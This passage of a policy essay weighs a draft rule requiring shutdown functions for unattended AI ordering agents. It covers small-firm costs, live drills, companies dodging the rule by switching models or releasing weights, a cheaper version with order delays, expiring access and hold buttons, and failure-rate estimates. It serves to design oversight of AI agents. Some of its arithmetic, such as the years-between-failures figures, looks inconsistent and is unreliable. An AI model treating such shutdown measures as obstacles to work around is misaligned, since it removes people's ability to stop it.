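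Cost is a more serious problem for small firms. Bhargava expects opposition to the American bill partly because shutdown functions are costly to build and many existing systems lack them. Suppose an outside assessor charges $50,000 a year. At $4,000 for each oversized order, the agents at 200 hospitals would cause about $400,000 in losses a year, so the assessor could easily be worth the price. With only five hospitals, the losses would be about $10,000. Small firms with modest hazards should be able to test themselves and share an assessor, perhaps through the cloud company. A small firm whose agent controls a waterworks should not get the same relief, because the firm's size does not limit the harm.

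Drills can also hurt people. The EU trading rules require firms to run stress tests at twice their recent peak volume without affecting live systems. A product maker can likewise run most tests on a copy of the agent. When a test involves a real hospital, a buyer can stand by to release urgent orders. For equipment that must never stop, the live test might mean handing control to an operator and ignoring the model's output.

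Companies may also avoid the rule by switching models. If it covered only models above a certain training cost, a product maker could use one that cost less to train. The draft prevents this by covering products that act unattended, whichever model they use. But it also gives developers a reason to release their weights openly, because they would then no longer have to withdraw them. To reduce that advantage, the requirement could make a developer publish, before release, the clauses it will no longer be able to meet and the dangers it has tested for. This would not recover any released copies. A product maker could also still move to a country without the rule, but a hospital could then refuse to buy any product that did not meet the requirement, wherever its maker was based.

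### The cheapest version worth having

A product maker could adopt a much shorter version without waiting for a law:

- Every order waits ten minutes, and a size check or a "hold" button can stop it without using the model.
- The agent's access to suppliers expires each day unless the product maker's conventional software renews it.
- A safety withdrawal has its own signal, which puts the product into its safe state instead of switching it to another copy.
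- Each company has an emergency contact, and the others call that person twice a year outside working hours.
- The companies run one live drill a year and tell customers how long it took and what kept running.

This version has no outside assessor and no maximum PFD. Under the same assumptions as before, the PFD for oversized orders would be about 0.055 if the annual drill revealed 70% of hidden faults. Across 200 hospitals, five or six oversized orders a year would get through, compared with about two under the full draft and 100 with no shutdown function.

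The full draft would therefore prevent about four more bad orders a year, worth roughly $15,000. Its three extra tests a year would cost $24,000 in staff time if each took one hour at every hospital, at $40 an hour. If oversized orders are the only risk, the short version is better value, provided each hospital accepts one such order getting through about every 36 years instead of every 50. If the same agent could also order the wrong drug, preventing even one more error could justify the extra tests.
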